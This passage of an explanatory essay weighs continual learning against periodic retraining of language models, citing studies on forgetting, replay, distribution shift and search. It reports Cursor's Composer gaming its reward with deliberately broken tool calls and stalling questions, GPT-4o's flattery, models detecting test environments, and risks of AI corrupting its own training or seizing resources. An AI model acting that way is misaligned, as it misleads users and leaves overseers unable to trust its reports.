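- **Gradually fade older data** when there is plenty of data but earlier periods still say something extra about the next one.

A developer rarely knows which of these applies, so Jeong and colleagues also combine them:

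β_k = α₁/K + α₂ × [1 if k = 1, otherwise 0] + α₃ × θ^(k−1) / (1 + θ + … + θ^(K−1)).

K is the number of periods, θ sets how quickly old data fades, and the three α values add up to 1. For example, with four periods, α values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and θ = 0.5, the weights from newest to oldest are about 62%, 18%, 12% and 8%. The developer can choose the values by cross-validation, trying several combinations and keeping the one that best predicts data left out of training.

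The method improved predictions on dated yearbook photographs, stock-market volatility and the length of New York taxi rides. Jeong and colleagues did not test it on language models, so the shop should compare it with equal weighting before relying on it.

The theory also assumes that changes not explained by known trends are random. A new returns policy isn't random, and it makes some old conversations wrong. The shop should correct or remove those conversations, because even at a low weight they would teach the model the old sixty-day rule.

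## The case for letting a model keep learning while in use

A frozen model repeats its mistakes until the next release. Supporters of continual learning therefore argue that the developer is wasting its best evidence, which is how the model performs in real use.

Suppose the shop handles 10,000 conversations a day, and one in 500 involves a new kind of warranty claim that the model misreads. That makes 20 wrong replies a day. If the model is retrained every ten weeks, the mistake lasts five weeks on average and produces 700 wrong replies, unless somebody notices and changes the model's instructions. A model that updated every five hours could in principle stop making the mistake after about four wrong replies. But four examples among some 2,000 conversations are a weak signal, so frequent updates will correct common mistakes much sooner than rare ones.

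### What only real use reveals

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed make the broadest version of the argument in a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, partly because it contains so many other agents. A model can only approximate the world roughly, so it has to keep adjusting its approximation to the part it is dealing with. Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake" because a program that generates it can only describe a small world.

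The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation and done well. Javed replied that their engineers must have found the gaps between simulator and road and fixed the simulator by hand. He accepts simulated practice, but would prefer an agent that learns its own simulator from experience and corrects it when a prediction fails, so that people don't have to keep it up to date. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities mostly from experience. VentureBeat quotes them as saying that this experience will eventually "dwarf the scale of human data".

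The hypothesis is a good reason to expect surprises after release, but a weaker reason to change the weights, since updating a document is sometimes enough. An incomplete simulator can also be useful. Cursor, the coding company, trains its models on real use, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulated coding environments have worked very well. They find it harder to simulate the person giving the instructions. This fits the tests in which simulated customers were politer and easier to serve than real ones.

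Training on real use avoids that problem because it doesn't need a simulated user. It also removes the clues that distinguish a simulation from real use. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment.

However, a model that keeps learning while in use can learn only from inputs it has already received. The first report of a burning toaster is as unfamiliar to it as to a frozen model, and learning can help only with later reports.

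### Learning a particular workplace

Another argument compares the model with a new employee. In a 2025 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel describes spending more than a hundred hours building language-model tools to edit transcripts and choose clips. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things about his audience and his taste, but the models did not improve with use.

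Patel compares writing better instructions for a model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries once and makes a mistake. The teacher sends the student away and writes notes on what went wrong, and the next student reads them and tries to play. No student would learn this way, however good the notes became. Patel found that models picked up his preferences during a long session but lost them when it ended. Automatic summaries only partly solved this. His coding assistant would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it.

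The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that learning on the job is very useful, but thought ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably handle Patel's podcast tasks. He thought nobody had made this easy to do, and that models failed at many other jobs for reasons unrelated to learning. He acknowledged that models are poor at judging whether their own work went well and learn less than people do from each example, but described both weaknesses as differences of degree that were already shrinking. If he is right, the employee argument shows that models need more training on the particular job, which could happen overnight or once a month.

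### Four ways to keep learning

"Keep learning" can mean several things, with different risks.

| Form | What changes | Who gets the lesson | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and memory | Text stored outside the model | One user or team | Delete the note |
| Add-on weights | A small extra set of weights | One user or company | Remove the set |
| Frequent central updates | The shared weights, every few hours or days | Everyone | Restore the previous version |
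| Constant change | Some or all of the weights, during use | The copy that is learning | Return to a saved copy |

Notes are the easiest to add, because the model stays frozen. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a model can learn this way. In one of its six kinds of task, a model answers 40 questions about a database with confusing table names and inconsistent price formats. It gets a higher reward for using fewer exploratory queries, so remembering what it has worked out helps. Halfway through, the tables change and some of that knowledge becomes wrong.

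To separate learning from ability, they also ran each system without any history. The gain is

(average with history − average without) / (maximum − average without).

If a system averages 40 points out of 100 without history and 55 with it, it has gained 15 of the 60 points it could have gained, or 25%. The best gain in the study, 25.4%, came from keeping the whole record in Claude Sonnet 4.6's context. When the same model kept its own notes instead, the gain fell to 18.2%. A more elaborate memory system called ACE gained 8.6% and cost the most to run. Systems often kept wrong early conclusions even after feedback. These results support Patel's doubts about summaries. However, the study left open whether changing the weights would have worked better, and stronger models have appeared since.

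Add-on weights can be very small. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a table of original weights W alone and adds the product of two thin tables:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The shop could keep one such set for its kettle department and another for furniture, and remove either without changing the original weights. Knoche (2026), in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, imagines a larger version, in which companies pay for custom weights that keep training on their code, documents and messages.

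In the most ambitious form of learning during use, the model's weights change constantly. Knoche describes Titans, a Google Research design with a separate memory network that adjusts its weights when the incoming text is surprising. The largest Titans model in the original experiments had 760 million weights, which is tiny by commercial standards. Javed says that updating an ordinary model on one example at a time badly damages what it has already learned. Sutton considers this "totally curable" if each weight learns at its own speed and the network keeps adding new units, but Javed thinks developers would have to train new models from scratch to use these methods. Their company, Oak Lab, is still working on the problem.

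### A coding model that updates every few hours

Cursor already makes frequent central updates. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. The programmer accepts or ignores each suggestion, which gives Cursor an immediate score. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the principle with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

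0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Training therefore pushes the model to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The version Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had far fewer bad ones to ignore.

Each round took one and a half to two hours. Short rounds keep the model up to date, and they also matter because this training method needs data from the current version of the model. After each update, Cursor has to release the new version and watch how people respond before it can correctly calculate the next update.

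In March 2026, Cursor described a similar process for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. A round takes about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version.
2. Software turns their reactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the weights.
4. The new version takes a set of automatic tests, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
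5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one.

Cursor also compared versions by giving them to different users. Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are modest, but they affect many edits because the product is heavily used.

Composer also learned to cheat. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, the model began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the number of edits was falling.

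Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is more likely in real use than in simulation but harder to get away with, because users who need working code will complain. That seems right for code that breaks, but it is less reassuring for faults that users enjoy, such as GPT-4o's flattery, which earned good ratings.

Cursor's process also resembles freezing and retraining, since each version is fixed for a few hours, passes tests and is then replaced. It doesn't provide what Patel wants, either. Javed complains that a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with "100,000 other people", because Cursor combines everybody's feedback into one update. Cursor says it is exploring versions for particular organisations.

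### When single mistakes are affordable

According to Paul Christiano, continued training is enough to deal with distribution shift when a setting is low-stakes, meaning that no small number of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour over a long time counts. For example, when customers start asking about something new, the model may do badly for a while. The developer can train it on the new conversations without having predicted the new questions, and it improves, so the bad period does little harm overall.

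To make this precise, suppose the model makes T decisions. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, and let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before the model has trained on what happened. Christiano's goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a model that behaves as intended throughout, within

c × ρ × k × √T,

where c is a constant. To get there, he values each possible reply, y, by how well things would turn out if the model gave that reply and behaved perfectly from then on. Call this value U_t(y) for decision t. The total loss is then

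Σ_t [U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)],

where y_t is the model's reply and y*_t is the reply of a model that behaves as intended. Each decision contributes its own shortfall, so a learning method that keeps the sum of the shortfalls small also keeps the total loss small. Mathematicians have proved that simple learning methods do this for one well-behaved class of problems, called convex problems. Neural networks fall outside that class, and Christiano offers only informal reasons to expect something similar from them.

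Dividing the limit by T gives a limit of c × ρ × k / √T on the average loss per decision. Making four times as many decisions halves this, which is why performance over time matters more here than any single new case. A shorter delay helps even more. Five hours is 1/336 of ten weeks, so with a steady flow of customers, the limit is also 1/336 as large.

The argument also applies to periodic retraining, with a longer delay. It favours continual learning only to the extent that faster updates shorten k, which also depends on how soon anyone finds out whether a decision was good. Composer's users react within an hour. If the shop gives a customer wrong legal advice, the mistake may go unnoticed for months, and nightly training would do little to shorten that wait. Cursor expects its feedback to become less frequent as models take on longer tasks, but clearer, because users will be judging finished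 work.

The argument fails for irreversible errors, because learning from them afterwards doesn't undo them. If a mistaken refund costs $20 and dangerous advice about a fire could cost $5 million, including the advice raises both ρ and the limit by a factor of 250,000. Christiano also assumes that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources before anyone retrains them. That is a fair assumption for a kettle shop but might not hold for much more powerful systems. He adds that even small steps can lead to a terrible outcome if people don't understand their combined effect.

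The other requirement is a good measure of success. Christiano's argument assumes there is one, because he proposed the low-stakes setting to study the problem of finding it separately. If the shop rewards its model for satisfied customers, continued training will reliably produce a model that satisfies customers, even when that means giving them refunds they aren't owed.

### Users who teach bad habits

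The best-known warning about letting a model learn while in use is Tay, an experimental chatbot with the character of a young American woman, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). Within hours it was repeating users' offensive messages, and then it began writing its own (eWeek, *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). Microsoft took it offline within a day and blamed a coordinated effort by some users. Its head of research, Peter Lee, apologised that Friday (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

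Tay is relevant to continual learning because strangers could change what it said to other people before anybody at Microsoft had checked the result, not because it repeated insults on request, which a frozen model can also do. In a system like Cursor's, a user's behaviour affects the next version only after training, tests and a decision to release it. Such a system also pools feedback, so 200 people conspiring among 100,000 equally active users would supply only 0.2% of it. If each customer has a separate copy, one user supplies all the feedback for that copy but can't spoil anyone else's. Neither arrangement helps much when most users honestly prefer the wrong thing.

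### Keeping up with a model that changes

Changing the weights makes earlier test results out of date, so supporters propose testing every version automatically, releasing it to a few users first and keeping the old weights. How well this works depends on the product's traffic. If an update introduced a fault that affected one request in a thousand, and Cursor sent 1% of Tab's requests to the new version, the fault would appear about 170 times in an hour. If the shop did the same with its 10,000 daily conversations, it would wait ten days on average to see the fault once. The shop therefore can't update every few hours and expect a trial on a few customers to catch rare faults. A five-hour cycle also leaves little time for testing by experts like those who thought the flattering GPT-4o felt slightly off.

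If 1,000 companies each had their own copy of the model, testing every copy with 3,000 conversations would take 3 million conversations per round. Knoche points out that separate copies also cost more to run, because a provider saves money by processing many users' requests together on the same weights. He expects the first uses to be ones where many people can share an update, or where a company gains enough to pay for its own. Patel hopes that copies will eventually combine what they learn, so that one model in effect learns from every job at once. That would keep the copies from diverging, but it would also spread anything bad that a copy learned in one workplace to all the others.

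Changes in a model's values are the hardest to test for. Knoche worries that later learning could shift the concepts that safety training relied on. If a model was trained to refuse deception, for example, and its concept of deception then changed, it would keep the same rule but apply it to different requests. Continual learning partly helps, because a developer who finds the fault can train against it that day instead of waiting for the next release. But the developer has to find it first, and the automatic tests contain only the kinds of deception that somebody thought to include. Knoche therefore expects safety work to rely less on testing before release, and more on monitoring models in use and limiting what they can change about themselves.

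## How fast a frozen model falls behind the world

Developers gain more from frequent updates when their models go out of date quickly. After the shop freezes its model, suppliers discontinue products, and customers start asking for different things in different words. The shop's tests also become outdated, because their questions come from an earlier period. These changes happen at different speeds and need different repairs.

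### Facts

A model's knowledge cutoff is roughly the date of the newest text in its training data. *Re-Search* (November 2026) used six models with cutoffs between June 2024 and August 2025, so they were 15 to 29 months behind at the time of the study.

In 2021, Lazaridou and colleagues showed that an early language model, Transformer-XL, got worse at predicting text written after its training period. But a model that predicts words less well can still do its job, as Dai, Teehan and Ren point out in *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024). They instead asked models to forecast events, using 31,510 questions generated from daily news between 2020 and 2024. Performance fell over that period by an average of about 22% on true-or-false questions and 11% on multiple-choice ones. Some decline is unsurprising, because the models had probably read about many of the earlier events. Giving them recent news articles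 improved their forecasts, but performance still fell over time.

A model's knowledge is also weaker for the period just before its cutoff. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) grouped questions by the year of the relevant medical guideline. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line from older guidelines to newer ones, with no sharp drop at the cutoff, plausibly because other texts have had more time to repeat the older guidelines. If the shop shortened its returns period a month before training, the training data would still contain far more pages giving the old one. A gradual decline also fits the earlier estimate of how often to retrain, which assumed that costs grow steadily.

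Software changes in a similar way. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on three popular code libraries, collections of ready-made functions that programmers use. GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 on functions that stayed the same across versions and 86.4 on functions that changed. In most models, the gap was widest for the latest versions, and closeness to the knowledge cutoff did not explain it.

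Models can also mistake new facts for false ones. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well models detect invented citations. On papers from 2024 and 2025, the false-alarm rates of four of the nine models rose by 35 to 62 percentage points. The shop's model could similarly tell a customer that a new kettle doesn't exist.

Models fall behind the world at different rates. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of legal questions, cites evidence that newer models are more capable but often decline faster on questions about the future. The measured decline also depends on how researchers build the test.

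### Requests from new times, users and places

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied changes in what people ask. Their method, LENS, used English messages from the WildChat conversations described earlier, sent between April 2023 and May 2024. They divided the messages in three ways:

- **Time:** 12 successive periods.
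- **User group:** how early people started using the service and how often they used it.
- **Place:** nine cities or states, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

This produced 192 settings in which a model trained on one set of messages answered messages from another. The two sets differed by time in 64 settings, by user group in 56 and by place in 72. The researchers trained three small models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on each of 27 training sets, giving 81 trained models. In every setting, GPT-4o compared the model's replies to 100 messages with those of a second model, built from the same base model but trained on data matching the test. For each message, it picked the better reply or declared a tie.

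The researchers also measured how much the messages differed. Their most sensitive measure, MAUVE, groups texts by similarity and compares how common each group is in the two sets. Scores range from 0 to 1, with higher scores for sets that are more alike. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96. The other measures looked at shared phrases, how well one set represented the other, and how well the trained model predicted the new messages.

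These are the averages for the three base models:

| What changed | Similarity (MAUVE) | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The study's headline figure, an average loss of 73%, is the average of the "Lost" column. It means that the models lost 73% of their comparisons with a rival trained on matching data, not that their accuracy fell by 73%. A reply can lose a comparison and still be useful. Two equally good models that tied in 16% of comparisons would each lose 42%, so the 44% loss rate for time reflects a fairly small disadvantage. This disadvantage tended to grow as the training data got older.

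New users and new places seem to matter far more than time, but the comparison isn't quite fair. In the time settings, the comparison model was trained on messages from all periods up to the test, so its training data resembled the older model's. In the other settings, the two models were trained on entirely different groups or places.

Repetition may also have exaggerated the losses. Some heavy users repeatedly sent the same template with small changes, so the rival model may have been trained on near-copies of the test messages. This could help explain why user groups had almost as many losses as places despite having the most similar messages of the three.

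The models were small and learned to follow instructions from narrow sets of messages, whereas large commercial models learn from much more varied examples. The data also come from a period when many people were still learning to use chatbots. When Seegmiller and Preum read a sample, they found that later messages tended to be longer and contain more explicit instructions. The results can't show how much performance today's largest models lose, but they suggest that the shop should test its model carefully before opening in a new country, even if the model has continued to work well for existing customers.

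Published text changes too. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate small model on each year of web text and tested it on the other years. They measured the extra error as

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t),

where L(s, t) is the prediction error on text from year t for a model trained on year s. The extra error grew smoothly with the distance between the years. It was larger when a model trained on the past and predicted the future than the other way round, and a deployed model always faces the harder direction.

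### Trying to prepare for next year's text

If language changes steadily, a developer might hope to predict the next change and adjust the model in advance. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested several ways of doing this without any data from the future. Let θ_t be the weights of the latest version and θ_{t−1} those of the version before it. The main methods were:

- **Averaging:** combine past versions as Σ α_i θ_i, where the shares α_i add up to 1.
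- **Shrinking:** multiply the latest weights by a number between 0 and 1, giving αθ_t, so that the model relies less strongly on current patterns.
- **Extrapolation:** continue in the direction of the last change, using θ_t + α(θ_t − θ_{t−1}).

The tasks included predicting and summarising news, sorting academic papers, and classifying satellite images and yearbook photographs. No method consistently beat using the latest version. Averaging often made results worse. Shrinking improved news prediction and summaries but did less well on the other tasks.

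Extrapolation did worse than the latest version. To find out why, the researchers chose α using future data, which a real developer wouldn't have. The best value was often below 1 and sometimes negative, so the most useful adjustment sometimes went backwards.

The language models in these experiments had at most 770 million weights, so a method that failed here might work better on a larger model. But a larger model would still face the basic problem that past changes don't determine future ones. Madaan and colleagues also found that, on news summaries, a model trained on old data and never updated had about 30% higher perplexity than one that had adapted to more recent data.

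### Old test results

A frozen model's score can change when the test questions come from a different period. Thomas and colleagues gave two GPT-5.6 models dated questions and grouped the scores by year. Both models scored lower on newer questions about scientific citations but higher on newer questions about the news. For both kinds of question, the most recent year's score was the best single predictor of the next year's.

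Suppose the shop's model scores 90%, 88%, 86% and 84% on conversations from four successive months, an average of 87%. If it scores 82% in the fifth month, the average was five points too high as a forecast, while the latest score was only two points too high.

The researchers found the same pattern with 19 open models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning, on 12 sets of dated questions. Predicting each year's score from the average of all earlier years gave a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. Using only the most recent of those years reduced the error to 2.0 points. Chronos-2, a more elaborate forecasting program, did only slightly better, at 1.9, but had a larger advantage with monthly data.

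Scores on coding tests went out of date faster. On LiveCodeBench, which regularly adds new programming problems, a month-old score was off by about 8 points on average and a year-old score by about 19. The models may have seen some of the older problems in training, which would make old scores too high. But when the researchers included only problems newer than each model's training cutoff, using the latest score still gave 39% less error than averaging past scores.

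Old results can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. In a test of sorting academic papers by subject, Llama-3.1-70B had the highest average past score in all 11 years the researchers tried to predict, but a version of Qwen3-32B was the best model in ten of them. This was the worst case they found. Choosing by recent scores or forecasts instead roughly halved the number of choices that lost more than two points of accuracy.

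Tests of up-to-date knowledge become easier as models learn the answers. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 answered 72.2% of the questions in FreshQA, an older test of changing facts, without searching the web. On the paper's own questions about news from November and December 2025, the model scored 21.5%.

The shop's 3,000 test conversations can become outdated even if the model is frozen. Before relying on an old result, the shop should test the same model on a sample of last month's messages.

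### What can be repaired without changing the weights

A developer can correct some of these problems while leaving the model frozen. The methods deal with different kinds of change:

| Method | What it can repair | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Facts that have changed, if the model checks them | Changes the model doesn't think to check |
| Documents in the prompt | Known changes in rules, products or software | Errors in outdated documents |
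| Memory | Facts and preferences from earlier conversations | Changes that nobody has mentioned |
| Adjusting internal activity | Some shifts in wording or in the mix of correct answers | Missing facts |

Search can greatly improve a model's answers about facts that changed after its training. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 such facts, such as a footballer's club or a company's chief executive. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 23.3% of the open questions correctly without search and 93.5% with it, excluding cases where it declined to answer.

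The remaining errors often happened because a model didn't read far enough. In one test in August 2026, Luna had to check whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It ran a search, opened none of the 18 results and said yes, citing the company's website. Enrique Lores had taken over in March. Luna didn't open any pages in more than half of the cases where it searched.

In a wider comparison of seven model set-ups, 6.4% of answers were out of date when the model opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it opened a page and cited it. Some of this gap may reflect differences between the models, since the least accurate one also opened the fewest pages. But a direct test supports the idea that reading the page helps. Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the right page itself, and none when the page was already in its prompt.

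A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, still accepted 8 of 49 with the page in its context. Walters and colleagues examined the model's internal activity in cases like this and found that the new answer was ahead at first, but the old one overtook it in the final stages of processing.

Accuracy also depends on the search software. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on recent news, GPT-5.2 scored 74% with the researchers' search tool and 90% with OpenAI's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% with the researchers' tool but only 40% with Anthropic's. The companies' tools had different search limits, so this isn't a fair comparison between them, but it shows that adding search doesn't guarantee a particular level of accuracy.

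Search also depends on the model detecting a possible change. Cipollone and colleagues point out that a model not trained on a new function will use one from its training data, which may still run, so nothing prompts it to look for documentation. Telling models which library version to use brought no measurable improvement. Adding a description of the required function raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, although part of that gain probably came from making the task clearer.

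Putting the current returns policy in every prompt avoids this problem and works very well if the document is right. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) studied 317 reversals of official guidance or rules in medicine, law, software and online platforms. Four open models followed an up-to-date document in 97% to 100% of trials.

The models also followed many outdated documents. Even without instructions to trust the document, an outdated one overturned 30% of Llama's correct answers and 37% of Qwen's. Telling the models to follow it raised these figures to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a more capable model, was no safer, since an outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

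Dates alone did little to solve this. But if the prompt stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 test cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 47. Smaller models improved less. So if the shop has to keep old policies on file, it should mark each one with the date it ended.

Memory is useful for things the shop never wrote down, such as a regular customer's preferred delivery time. It also keeps newer knowledge separate from the weights. *Evolve* (2026) describes mixing the two as an obstacle to checking and updating a model's knowledge. But saved notes go out of date like any other document. In the database tests described earlier, systems with memory often kept their early conclusions after the tables changed.

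A more unusual approach is to adjust the model's internal activity while it runs. Shin, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *TARDIS*, first average the activity that texts from the training period produce, then do the same for texts from the new period. The difference between the averages is a steering vector, v. For each new text, they change the activity h to

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the size and direction of the adjustment. This needs examples from the new period, but nobody has to label them with correct answers.

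The method improved accuracy by up to 19.2% for particular pairs of years, but the average gains were much smaller. Average accuracy rose from 83.8% to 85.9% at identifying where AI papers appeared, from 69.4% to 71.7% at identifying tweet writers' political party, and from 78.5% to 79.0% at identifying which news outlet published an article.

The best direction depended on the kind of shift. A positive α moved the activity towards the new period and helped when the mix of correct answers had changed. A negative α made new text look more like the training text, which helped when the vocabulary had changed. A developer has to know which change matters more, or try both directions on labelled examples. Shin and colleagues tested only small models that classify text, so the method may not work as well for a model that writes replies. It also can't supply new facts, such as the new returns policy.

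Changes in what customers ask for are harder to fix this way. A document can explain a new repair service, but the model may still handle repair requests badly if it has never practised them. Written instructions and a few worked examples might be enough, but LENS compared models with different training and didn't test whether a better prompt could close the gap between them.

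## What is lost and gained when the weights are updated

Training the shop's model to handle repair requests changes weights it also uses to process refunds, deal with late parcels and turn away fraudsters. Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities or behavior when a model trains on new material.

### How new training damages old abilities

Suppose a toy model has a single weight, w, and always predicts that a delivery will take w days. Kettles take one day and sofas take three. Training on kettles gives w = 1. Training on sofas afterwards gives w = 3, and the model is now off by two days on kettles. Training on both in equal numbers gives w = 2, which is off by one day on each.

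If we add a second weight, v, that counts only for sofas, the model answers w for a kettle and w + v for a sofa. With w = 1 and v = 2, it would be right about both. But if it starts with w = 1 and v = 0 and trains only on sofas, ordinary training raises both weights equally, because each has the same effect on the sofa answer. Training stops at w = 2 and v = 1, where the sofa answer is right but the kettle answer is one day too high. If we mix kettles back in, training settles on w = 1 and v = 2. To learn sofas and still be right about kettles, the model therefore needed both the second weight and kettles in its training data.

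In a model with billions of weights, let g_new be the gradient of the error on new examples, meaning the direction of change in the weights that raises that error fastest. Let g_old be the same for old examples. A small training step of size η moves the weights against g_new, which changes the error on old examples by about

−η × (g_old · g_new).

Training on repairs also improves the model's handling of returns if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and worsens it if they point in opposite directions.

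Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, showed both requirements in real networks. They taught a very small language model to add numbers, then to reverse digits, then to sort them, and then to do a different kind of addition. With ordinary training, learning each new task made the model forget the earlier ones. When they mixed in examples of the earlier tasks, the model forgot nothing.

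They also trained two models mostly on English and then on Spanish. One had seen 20 fragments of text per weight and could improve its Spanish without harming its English. The other had seen 17,000 per weight and had little capacity left, so its Spanish could improve only if its English got worse. This is a problem for developers, who often train small models on enormous amounts of text to make them cheap to run.

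Some of the damage may come from changes to the output weights for words the new text rarely uses. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) found that forgetting was concentrated in those weights. If the repair conversations never mention sofas, for instance, the weights that help the model write "sofa" can still change. A one-line change to the training algorithm removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight set-ups, with models of up to 12 billion weights, but training was unstable in the eighth.

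### Replay

Mixing old examples into new training is called replay, and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted defence against forgetting. In its simplest form, the developer minimises

L_total = L_new + λ L_replay,

where L_new is the error on the new examples, L_replay is the error on the old ones, and λ sets how much the old ones count.

A company that adapts somebody else's model usually doesn't have the original training data, but Marek and colleagues found that the model can generate a substitute. They gave a small Llama model only the marker that opens a document, and it wrote text resembling its training data, such as medical abstracts, fairy tales and computer code. They then trained it on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, while penalising any change in its predictions on the text it had written. The model learned Verilog, and its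 scores on tests of science and general knowledge barely fell.

Deciding how much old data to include is harder, especially for a developer that updates a model many times. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested this in *TiC-LM* with 114 successive snapshots of the web, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on the first snapshot and then updated it on each later one in turn. In the most balanced version, half of the data in each update came from the current snapshot and half from all the earlier ones, and the training steps gradually got smaller.

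For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, with data cutoffs about two years apart, each on all the snapshots available by its cutoff. The table shows how much worse each approach was at predicting web text than a model trained from scratch on everything up to July 2024. The figures are differences in perplexity, so lower is better.

| Method | Text processed (tokens) | Older text | Current text | Future text |
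|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates without replay | 440 billion | +8.5% | −1.1% | +15.6% |
| Updates with half old data | 440 billion | −0.2% | +1.6% | +16.6% |
| Retraining from scratch | 1,160 billion | −0.3% | +3.8% | +17.7% |

Updating with replay did as well as retraining from scratch on older text and better on current text, while using 2.6 times less compute. The advantage on current text is partly due to timing, because the retrained models were up to two years old when tested. The updated model had also processed twice as much text in total as the last of the retrained models. When Li and colleagues compared models that had processed equal amounts of text, retraining from scratch did better. On 22 ordinary tests of ability, the final retrained model averaged 50.6% and the updated one 49.3%.

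A developer that wants a new version every month can save a lot by updating the old one. There is still a reason to train from scratch when a developer needs a single model to be as good as possible.

### When old data gets in the way

The best amount of replay depended on the subject. Li and colleagues also tested how well the models predicted answers to maths questions, answers on the programming site Stack Overflow, and the manuals for two code libraries, NumPy and PyTorch. NumPy dates from 1995 by their account and PyTorch from 2016. These are the differences in perplexity for current material:

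| Subject | No old data | Half old data | Equal share for every snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answers | +3.0% | −0.8% | −2.5% |
| NumPy manual | +7.3% | +3.9% | +3.9% |
| Stack Overflow answers | +4.6% | +6.7% | +9.1% |
| PyTorch manual | −0.2% | +3.3% | +12.6% |

With equal shares, less than 1% of the text in the last update was new. That suits maths, where an answer from 2014 is still correct, but it suits PyTorch less well because much of the replayed text was written before PyTorch existed. The shop's old conversations would probably still help the model learn to calm an angry customer, but they could teach it an outdated returns period.

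Li and colleagues suggested that future methods might adjust the amount of replay as they go. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, do this by making old and new examples compete for places in each round of training. Every candidate example x gets a score,

L_now(x) − L_ref(x),

where L_now is the model's current error on it. For a new example, L_ref is the error of a copy that has already trained fully on the new material, so the score measures how much the model has left to learn. For an old example, L_ref is the error of the original model, so the score measures how much the model has forgotten. The highest-scoring examples go into the next round. At the start nothing has been forgotten and new material fills the round, and old material returns as the model begins to slip.

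The researchers used this method to teach legal text to a Nemotron model with 12 billion weights. It learned the legal text as well as a model trained with a fixed 10% of old data, but its error on general text rose 43% less, and it lost 4.9 points on tests of ability, compared with 6.7 for the other model. The method also worked with Qwen3.5-9B, whose original training data is not public, but the benefit on tests of ability was smaller because the researchers had to replay another model's data.

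The drawback is that someone must first train the extra copy on the new material. That is reasonable for a company that adapts a model to law once, but it would be hard to justify for nightly updates. *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (Cho, Chunara and Cha, 2026) addresses a different shortage, in which only a few old examples remain. Its method uses the original model to generate more inputs like them, then weakens any update that would change that model's answers. In the Qwen3 family, the method recovered a larger share of the lost performance in bigger models.

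### An unchanged average can hide changed answers

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) updated six open models with web pages from after their knowledge cutoffs and found very little net forgetting. Five of the six got better at answering questions about news from both before and after their cutoffs. The average score on 13 general tests stayed within one percentage point of the original for every model.

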